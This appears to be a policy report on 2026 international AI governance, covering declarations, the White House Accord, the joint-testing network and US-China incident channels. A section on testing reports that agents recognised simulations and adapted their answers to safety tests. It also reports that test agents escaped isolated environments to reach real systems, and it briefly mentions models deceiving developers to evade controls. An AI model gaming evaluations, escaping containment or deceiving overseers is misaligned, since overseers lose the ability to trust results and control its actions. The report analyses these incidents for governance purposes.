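Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on both the launch list of the Call for Control and the Dutch list for the Paris Call. Another 15 countries, including Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore, appear on the first list but not the Dutch one, though some of them may be among Macron's 18. The Paris Call's terms are more demanding for governments, which could explain part of the gap.

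### Why the United States stays out

Stanciuc does not say why the United States did not sign the Paris Call. The White House had explained its general view nine months earlier in *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, spoke in New Delhi of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". The delegation presented this as an offer to allies, who could have advanced AI of their own by using American technology, so the policy serves American exporters as well as American independence.

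The United States already held this position before that speech. In February 2025 it refused to sign the final statement of the Paris AI Action Summit, as did Britain, even though the statement set no limits on frontier models. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) found the American view unchanged a week after the Call for Control.

The US government objects less to texts that require little. MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, observed that the New Delhi declaration endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures", in line with the administration's views. The US also hosted the G20 meeting that produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and reviving factories.

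The United States is willing to work in international groups. In 2025 it announced Pax Silica, a group of countries that are home to leading technology companies. According to The National (2026), the group's aims include reliable supply chains, trustworthy systems, energy and critical minerals. Such a group lets the United States choose its partners and bargain over things it wants, whereas a safety declaration mainly calls for it to restrain its own firms.

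Rivalry with China is the other likely reason. Støre said he hears President Trump saying that only beating China matters, but that is a critic's paraphrase. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump himself has acknowledged some of AI's risks but has also called warnings of existential danger a "HOAX".

The American case has some merit. Most of the leading developers are American, so a common limit would fall mainly on the United States, while many of the governments voting for it would have nothing to give up. If China then ignored the limit, the US would have slowed down for no gain in safety. This is a reason for any limit to bind China and be open to checks by others, but it does not show that the US would lose by sharing test methods or warning other countries about an escaped system.

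### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, eight days after the launch of the Call for Control, Trump and the heads of large AI companies announced an American alternative. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. The Accord therefore applies to the frontier models that these companies already build.

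The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board scrutiny, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The headline's phrase "morally binding" is fair, because the Accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) confirms in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The government therefore cannot use the Accord to fine a company that breaks its word or to stop it from releasing a model.

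Two months later, on 3 December, the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. This order is awkward because the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before they know what minimum standards the auditors should check against. Until then, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but this won't show whether those rules are good enough.

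*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". That was accurate in September, but the December deadlines make it slightly less so, since people can check whether a company has an outside auditor on New Year's Day. The Paris Call contains no promise that anyone could check so soon.

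Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was also considering whether to give the Accord legal force. Even without a law, companies may feel pressure to keep their promises. The National noted that the administration, despite its talk of deregulation, had been willing to act against Anthropic after the company refused to remove protections from its technology. A company might comply with the Accord because it fears similar treatment, but an administration could also use the same power to get safeguards removed.

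For other countries, the main weakness is that the companies made their promises to the US government. None of these reports describes a right for foreign governments to see the audits or help write the standards. If an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that hospitals in Kenya use, the Accord does not entitle Kenya to be told.

### What China wants instead

The Irish Times reported that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within the framework of the United Nations. This position helps explain which agreements China has and has not signed. It signed at Bletchley and again at the Paris summit of February 2025, where many developing countries took part and access to AI was a main theme. It attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement, and it was not on the launch list of the Call for Control, which Norway and Finland led. Stanciuc gives no Chinese explanation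 for staying out of the Paris Call, so a preference for the UN is only the most plausible reason.

The UN suits China because China has a veto in the Security Council and good relations with many developing countries, whose votes count equally in the General Assembly. A club of rich democracies can set rules without China, and might combine them with controls on the chips that Chinese developers need.

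Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* reported that Chinese Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai by proposing a global AI cooperation organisation, which might be based there. China released a *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at the same time. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reads the plan as part of a strategy to present China as the champion of multilateralism, in contrast to American export controls and talk of dominance. Its analysts thought the plan was more useful as a sign of China's direction than as a detailed programme.

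The Chinese and American governments both use the word "sovereignty", but they mean different things by it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, China means state control of computing power and data, which it promotes abroad through diplomacy in the style of its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The American version relies on private companies and alliances among democracies. Both governments can therefore easily sign a clause on sovereignty without resolving their differences. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the two were moving further apart by the summer of 2026.

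James Lewis, a technology policy specialist who writes for CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that China might enter talks in order to slow American progress. He says that in conventional arms control, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. An AI capability threshold set just above the best Chinese models would likewise restrain only American companies for as long as the American lead lasted. American negotiators could do the reverse by proposing strict rules for open-weight models, which Chinese companies publish more often. A threshold would be harder to rig if it applied to both open and closed models and stayed in force as trailing companies caught up.

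### How much of the frontier the signatories cover

Google and Meta are the most surprising absentees from Paris, because both made the Seoul commitments in 2024 and joined the White House Accord. Stanciuc reports no explanation from either. Meta had objected to European rules before. In July 2025 it declined to sign the EU's code of practice, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Paris clauses on liability could have raised similar worries, though this explanation fits Google less well because it signed the EU code. Both companies may instead have preferred to make promises to their own government.

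A rough count across eleven companies that build large general-purpose models shows how much these absences matter. Six are in the United States (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), one is in France (Mistral AI), and four are in China (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI).

| Text | Signers among the eleven | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | 8 of 11, or 73% |
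| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI through SpaceX | 5 of 11, or 45% |
| Paris Call, list of 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 4 of 11, or 36% |

The choice of these eleven companies is debatable, and the count gives a company with hundreds of millions of users the same weight as one with far fewer. But on any reasonable list, the Paris Call would not come close to full coverage unless Google, Meta and the Chinese developers signed it. Seven of the eleven have signed the Paris Call or the Accord, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed both.

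How much protection a 36% share gives depends on the danger. With loss of control, each developer that adds containment and a working off switch removes one possible source of an accident, so partial coverage gives partial protection. With misuse, the attacker can choose the model. If four companies block help with a weapon and a fifth offers an equally capable model without safeguards, the attacker will use the fifth. Partial coverage therefore protects against misuse much less than one would expect from the percentage, at least once the unguarded model is good enough for the attacker's purpose.

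The EU's AI Act applies to Google, Meta and the Chinese developers when they offer their most advanced models in the EU, even if they have not joined a declaration.

### Why companies cannot easily agree among themselves

Companies could agree on limits with one another, but competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty contains a similar ban.

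If three developers agreed not to release any model above a certain capability threshold until all three had better safeguards, a court might treat this as an agreement between rivals to withhold a product, even though engineers would consider it a sensible precaution. Customers would have to wait, and no firm would have to fear that another would get ahead. In the United States, customers who can prove that such an agreement was illegal and cost them money can recover three times their loss.

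Safety is an unreliable defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence and said that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. AI developers who said that racing made their products unsafe would be making much the same argument.

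The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do. Publishing a method for testing models is fairly safe, because it leaves each company free to compete. Warning a rival about a security flaw is usually defensible. Exchanging planned release dates is much riskier, and agreeing to delay a release is the riskiest of all, although it would also do the most to stop a race.

Companies can lower the antitrust risk by making separate promises to a government, as they did in the Accord, instead of to each other, but this does not fully protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known of and encouraged it. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer does not stop private lawsuits.

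Only legislation removes the antitrust problem. If a law requires every developer to hold back a model that fails a test, companies that do so are obeying the law, not conspiring. Congress could also exempt certain conversations from antitrust law, as it did in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Large developers could use a broad exemption to slow down together when it suited them, or to write standards too expensive for smaller rivals to meet. An exemption limited to test results and incident warnings, with officials present, would avoid most of this. Joint limits on releases are better left to governments, so it matters more which governments take part.

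### More members or firmer promises

Lewis argued in 2025 that every additional participant makes an agreement harder to reach. He would not start at the United Nations, whose membership he considers too diffuse, and he would not give company leaders equal standing with states, because negotiations could turn into seminars. He also thinks an agreement needs the personal backing of leaders in the major nuclear powers and would have limited value without China.

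Simple arithmetic supports his first point. If all governments must agree to a demanding clause, and each independently has a 95% chance of accepting it, the chance that it passes is about 74% with six governments (0.95^6), 36% with 20, and about one in 20,000 with the 193 members of the UN. Real governments influence one another and can trade concessions, so these numbers are only an illustration. In practice, negotiators usually soften a clause rather than let the whole text fail.

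Since 2023, smaller groups have tended to make firmer commitments. The commitments from Paris were firmer than those from the larger meeting at Bletchley, and one government working with six companies produced deadlines within about two months. A larger group of 16 companies also accepted a common deadline at Seoul, but each company wrote its own safety framework, so they did not have to agree on what was safe.

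Having participants sign individually, as in Paris, is one way to avoid the trade-off between the number of signatories and the strength of the agreement. Countries that sign late, such as Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, don't weaken the agreement as long as the host doesn't soften the first draft to attract them.

Lewis's conditions are hard to satisfy together. The smallest group that would meet them is the United States, China and Russia, and he expects Europe and perhaps India to insist on joining. Even this short list includes the governments least willing to negotiate, and limiting the number of parties would not change that. His objection to including companies is also weaker for AI than for missiles, which governments own, because companies own the frontier models and employ most of the people who understand them. A commitment to be able to shut down a model during training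 would mean little unless the developers had made it.

Smaller states want a say because they are exposed to the risks, which was also the basis of Mottley's demand in Bridgetown for a way to cut off a company's models. A country with no frontier developer can still suffer when someone uses a model to attack its hospitals or start an epidemic, and it may have fewer specialists to respond. Leaving such countries out is both unfair and imprudent, because an attacker can work from any of them and any of them may be the first to notice that something has gone wrong. Kenya, Moldova and South Africa signed the Call for Control, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call, so the demand for a say extends beyond the Caribbean summit.

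Exposure to a risk is a good reason to consult a state, warn it and help it with testing, but a weaker reason to give it a veto over a technical limit on someone else's model. The two positions could therefore be combined if a few states with AI developers negotiated the limits, while a much larger group received incident warnings and test results and could press for changes before the text was final.

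The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on two rivals first agreeing with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and countries without nuclear weapons then obtained stronger provisions on peaceful technology and disarmament. Nearly every country has since joined. The treaty is binding and has far more members than any AI declaration, so a large membership does not by itself prevent strong commitments.

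Frontier AI has no such pair yet. Britain hopes to help create one and, according to Stanciuc, Burnham called his country a potential "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China. He said this on the eve of his first meeting with Trump, when Britain had not signed the Call for Control. By 10 November it had signed the Paris Call, which neither the United States nor China had joined. This makes Britain look a little less neutral, but it also gives Burnham a text to borrow from. A promise to warn other governments about serious incidents would be a sensible clause to propose first to the United States and China, because it would not require either of them to slow down.

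## Shared testing of frontier models

A government can warn others about a dangerous model only if someone has found out what the model can do. Developers test their own models, but they also profit from releasing them, so governments have set up AI security institutes to do their own testing. Nine countries and the European Union have linked their institutes in the Network and have practised testing models together since 2024. The Network does not include China, but it does include the United States, which stayed out of the autumn's declarations.

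### How a joint evaluation works

A government that wants to test whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks needs access from the developer, which decides how much to give. With black-box access, testers can only send the model requests and read its replies, as a customer would. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found this insufficient for many rigorous audits. Deeper access can include the model's internal workings or a version without its usual filters. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on recent failures, describes British tests of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The testers turned off the developers' cyber security filters and allowed internet access to measure the most the agents could do.

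A developer can refuse to give a government access to its models, but a powerful government can pressure it to agree. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI first limited its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July 2026. A country with no frontier developer would probably not have obtained the same delay. By August the White House had completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models before release, though Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that companies can decline.

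The testers then need tasks, computers and people who can judge the answers. Judging answers about weapons may require classified knowledge, so some staff need security clearance, and an institute cannot simply send its questions to a foreign colleague. Testers also have to bring out the model's best performance, which is called capability elicitation, because a badly worded request or a tight time limit can make a capable model look harmless.

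If a model completes 60% of the hacking tasks in a test, someone must have decided what score is dangerous before that result can show whether the model is too risky. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer decides. An institute can say that it considers the model too dangerous to release, but the developer chooses how to respond unless national law lets an authority stop the release.

Finally, the institute tells other governments as much as the developer's terms and its own government's secrecy rules allow. Those governments may receive a conclusion without the tasks or transcripts behind it, and they will find that conclusion hard to rely on unless they know and trust the methods used. Much of the Network's work has been on making those methods consistent.

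### The Network and its change of name

Ten institutes and government offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the founders as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership has not changed. The United States was the first chair.

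After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The founders described their aim as advancing AI safety, but the members now talk about measurement science, public trust and the adoption of AI. The new wording probably made it easier for the United States to remain a member.

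The Network's members ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise. Since then, the members have mainly written guidance. In February 2026, they set out where they agreed on automated tests, in which software (often another AI model) grades the answers. NIST, the American standards agency, also announced this agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. A fuller guide followed in July, when the Network met in Seoul.

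That guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators. It advises them to define exactly what they are measuring before they start, check a sample of automated grades against human ones, and record every change they make to a test. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, how to interpret results, or human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person compared with, say, an internet search. A government would need guidance on these topics most when deciding whether a model gives a novice dangerous help. The members plan to cover agents next.

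### Two exercises and their results

The Network's first exercise was a pilot by the United States, Britain and Singapore. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second, which tested whether safeguards hold outside English. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents. All ten members except the United States joined the third exercise.

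For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, some harmless and others designed to draw out harmful answers. Singapore ran the tests, a separate AI model graded the replies, and people fluent in each language graded them again. In one strand of the third exercise, agents received simulated tools and tasks such as finding a forged passport or sending a file that contained a password. In the other, they tried to solve hacking puzzles.

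| | Languages, 2025 | Fraud and data leaks, 2025 | Hacking puzzles, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Singapore | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two, unnamed | Two open models, unnamed |
| Tasks | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | 119 puzzles, with ten attempts at each |
| Main result | On average 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's | On average one agent passed about 46% of tasks, and the other about 23% | The choice of puzzle set affected success more than any setting did |
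| Disagreement between AI and human graders | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | 15% to 41%, depending on grader and language | Not reported for puzzle scores |

Models did slightly worse outside English, although they protected privacy better in some other languages than in English. A common failure was to give a warning and then the harmful advice anyway. The AI grader often accepted these answers because of the warning.

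The agents' scores look alarming next to the chatbots', and Seah and colleagues think the gap may reflect a real difference in safety. But they warn against comparing the two exercises directly, because the models, tasks and risks differed. Both teams said learning how to test mattered more to them than the results. Neither exercise involved a joint decision on whether a developer should release a model.

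### Why the numbers were hard to compare

One difficulty was deciding what counted as safe. An agent passed a malicious task only by refusing it outright, and it failed some harmless tasks if it could not use the tools. Lack of skill could also raise an agent's score. In the tests on leaks of sensitive information, one agent appeared eight percentage points safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that this was only because the agent was worse at following the malicious instructions hidden in Farsi files, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

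Differences in law and culture also caused problems. One prompt asked for help that would infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian graders of the Cantonese answers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. The same score could therefore mean different things in different countries.

The results were also quite noisy. If an agent passes 46% of 156 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.078). In the fraud and leaks strand, the teams ran each combination of language and model only once. Many gaps between languages are too small to mean much.

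Some faults were in the tests themselves. One hacking puzzle directed the agents to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The puzzles could still be solved, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. An institute that had fixed the faults would have reported higher scores for the same models.

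NAAIMES deals with part of this by separating how a model produces an answer from how evaluators grade it. Grading should always be the same, but the instructions given to the model may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because wording that suits one model may hold another back. This flexibility is sensible, but it allows two institutes to follow the guide and still get different results if one is better at drawing out a model's abilities.

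### What the Paris plan would add

The Paris signatories promised a common framework, standard format and public repository, which could reduce these differences. The 2025 exercises suggest that, alongside any percentage score, the format should include the exact model version, the number of tasks and attempts, the margin of error, the tools and computing budget allowed, and who or what graded the answers. With these details, another institute could repeat the test or at least see why its own result differed.

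Developers may train models, deliberately or not, on questions published in a public repository. The models then score well because they have seen the answers, and NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to prevent this. The repository would work better for methods and results than for test questions, some of which the institutes would have to exchange privately.

The signatories want the Network to help, but only four of its ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) were on the Government of the Netherlands' list of signatories. The other six did not promise to follow a Paris framework, so the signatories cannot assume the whole Network will adopt it.

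### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report collects existing findings, whereas joint tests produce new evidence. Bengio and colleagues published the latest full edition in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 independent experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available safeguards work, but does not recommend particular policies. This gives governments that disagree about regulation a common account of the facts.

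Bengio and colleagues identify an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. They also found it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This weakens any agreement that treats a passed test as proof of safety.

The report has no testing programme of its own and depends on what companies, institutes and researchers disclose. A yearly report was also too slow, so the experts issued two shorter updates in late 2025. A shared repository of current results would be as useful to the writers as to the testers.

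### When a model notices the test

Seah and colleagues saw signs that some agents had detected they were in a simulation. In the English tests, this happened at least twice with one model and five times with the other. One agent made up a false identity for an application, described the task as an exercise and added a reminder to use such simulations responsibly. OpenAI has since said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report from The Decoder summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*.

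Good test results are less informative than bad ones, because a model may refuse a harmful task only because it recognised the test, whereas carrying out the task shows that it can. Seah and colleagues recommend using more realistic tasks and tools, and examining the agent's reasoning and actions as well as the outcome.

Realistic tests also carry risks. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's agents reached real systems after their testers had told them they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues had used imitation tools partly to avoid such accidents. Testers therefore need environments that look real to the model but have no route to outside systems, and the OpenAI case shows how hard these are to build.

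### Access that a company can withdraw

By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had called for independent evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and others responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that no frontier AI company own or govern an evaluator, that evaluators have no other significant business with such companies, and that evaluators' pay never depend on their findings. They also asked that evaluators control what they write and disclose what access they had. The signatories want each company to use several evaluation organisations and let them disagree in public.

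These conditions would make reports more credible, but a company could still end the arrangement. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Legally requiring companies to allow testing would address the independence problem more directly. According to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits. Such audits would secure access but would not make a poor test more accurate, so lawmakers would also have to specify what evaluators may see and how they should test.

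### Results too dangerous to publish

Some findings from shared testing would help attackers. A list of requests that get past a model's safeguards is as useful to someone who wants to misuse the model as it is to a developer. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons raise the same problem.

Canada's institute proposes selective disclosure, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks. This is better than publishing nothing, although outsiders could not fully repeat the work. Institutes with cleared staff could fill some of the gap by sharing the withheld material confidentially, at least where their governments trust each other.

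The White House has been more secretive. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House did not publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. Keeping test questions secret is easy to defend, but if the general method is also secret, foreign institutes cannot tell whether an American result means the same as theirs.

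### Countries that contribute but do not run the tests

Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. Kenya translated and graded answers in Kiswahili and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the records do not show it running a model in any of them. AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya's staff were well placed to spot errors in a grading system they did not control.

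Money is only part of the explanation, since Canada is rich and did not run models either. The records do not show whether either country wanted to. But resources matter in much of Africa, where the UN Development Programme estimates that only 5% of AI specialists have adequate computing power. By contrast, Britain's latest budget added £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

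Adan and colleagues propose that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. They also want funding for several years and dedicated computers for African institutes. France's institute suggests that teams with few resources first identify the decision a test should inform, then run a light version and continue only if it finds something. Pairs of institutes can also pool their staff, as Singapore and South Korea did for *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). This follow-up to the third exercise tested how agents handle sensitive data in 12 routine office and web tasks.

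Burnham's offer to share the British institute's expertise could help countries sooner than new laboratories would. If British staff choose the tasks and run the models, however, the other country still has to accept their judgement. Training its own staff and giving them their own access to the models would take longer, but they could then test the models on the frauds and languages that matter at home and repeat the tests when a new model appears.

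## Reporting serious incidents across borders

Even a country with its own testers will miss some dangers, because a model can behave differently in real use than in a test. When something goes wrong, other governments usually depend on whoever noticed first to tell them. The EU and California require AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. For reporting between countries, there are so far only general promises and a planned communication line between Washington and Beijing.

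### From a company's logs to a foreign government

If an AI agent gets out of a developer's test environment and damages the computers of a water company abroad, someone at the developer has to notice, decide how serious the incident is, and tell a national authority. That authority then has to warn other governments, which may need to act together. Those governments may not get the warning if the developer or the authority fails at any of these steps.

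The developer is best placed to notice an incident because it holds the logs of what its agents did. The water company may see the damage sooner, but it will probably know only that the traffic came from a rented server. The Paris signatories did not promise any internal monitoring. In the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask developers to look for serious incidents in sources such as news reports and incident databases, and to make it easy for users to report them. These sources are of little use if the incident happened inside the developer's own laboratory.

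Existing frameworks classify AI incidents differently. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that reports from different countries can be compared, but leaves each country to decide how to respond. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Most of the categories in California's law also require death, injury or a catastrophe, though one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The Paris signatories wrote no categories of their own, and their reporting clause does not mention biological incidents.

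Deadlines for reporting to an authority depend on the harm. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyber security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. China gives network operators only a few hours to report major cyber security incidents, but those rules cover network breaches from any cause.

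Officials who want to warn another country have much less guidance. Under the EU code, developers report to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities within the EU. California may pass reports on to the US federal government, but its law does not provide for sharing them with foreign governments. The Call for Control and the Paris signatories both supported warnings between governments, but neither named a recipient or set a time limit.

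If nobody was in imminent danger, a company in California could lawfully wait two weeks before reporting an intrusion abroad. The state would then have to inform Washington before a federal official could warn the country affected, and a joint response would start even later. If copies of a model were spreading through servers in a dozen countries, somebody would have to ask the cloud companies in each country to shut the copies down, and no government has agreed to coordinate that.

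### Employees who report when the company does not

If a company decides not to report an incident, outsiders may hear of it only from an employee. The Paris governments promised channels for such reports, and the EU's AI Office has also run an anonymous channel since November 2025. California's law requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, and it protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who discover a problem get less protection.

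Under American trade secrets law, an employee who reports a suspected crime or other violation in confidence to a federal, state or local official is immune from a lawsuit for revealing a trade secret, but this immunity does not extend to reports to foreign officials. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco who used a channel that France had opened under the Paris Call could therefore be taking a legal risk that the French government cannot remove. The immunity also covers only reports of suspected violations of law, and an alarming incident may not involve one.

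### The US-China dialogue, May to November 2026

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then stopped. At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks. Officials next discussed AI on 20 September in New York, during trade negotiations between Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains only one sentence about AI.

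Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The talks on it did not cover American export controls on chips. That was probably wise, because the two governments disagree much more about chips than about warnings.

China's Commerce Ministry called the New York talks the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade officials meet often and can reach their leaders quickly. But a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks, and neither the US Treasury nor the Chinese Commerce Ministry tests models. Trump also sounded less keen than his Treasury secretary, publicly rejecting AI guardrails while the talks went on (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking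 AI guardrails*, 2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and both governments published the results within a day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use this term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council, whose wording is almost identical but refers to AI throughout. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also uses "AI".

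The difference in terms is mostly symbolic, since the US administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But most people take the word to mean AI far beyond human ability, so if an ordinary chatbot helped someone attack a power grid, an official who did not want to report it could argue that no superintelligence was involved.

The larger problem is that neither government defined "incident". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Analysts still saw some value in the summit because its working groups could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

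On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the EconoTimes article *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

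Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. The next day Bessent announced a more specific result, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

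Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention any such agreement, although one would fit with what Xi said about human control. Neither Xinhua nor Reuters mentions the incident channel. So the November exchange seems to have produced an understanding about military decisions, which only the American side has described, but no published progress on how the two countries would warn each other. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

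### Why the channel differs from a hotline

Berkowitz writes that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union actually set up a teleprinter link in 1963, because typed messages left less room for misunderstanding than speech. The comparison is fair in one respect, since both lines are meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers and might well suspect American intelligence. A quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation.

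A hotline for reporting incidents works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The two governments could build that habit by using the hotline for minor incidents, or just for regular tests.

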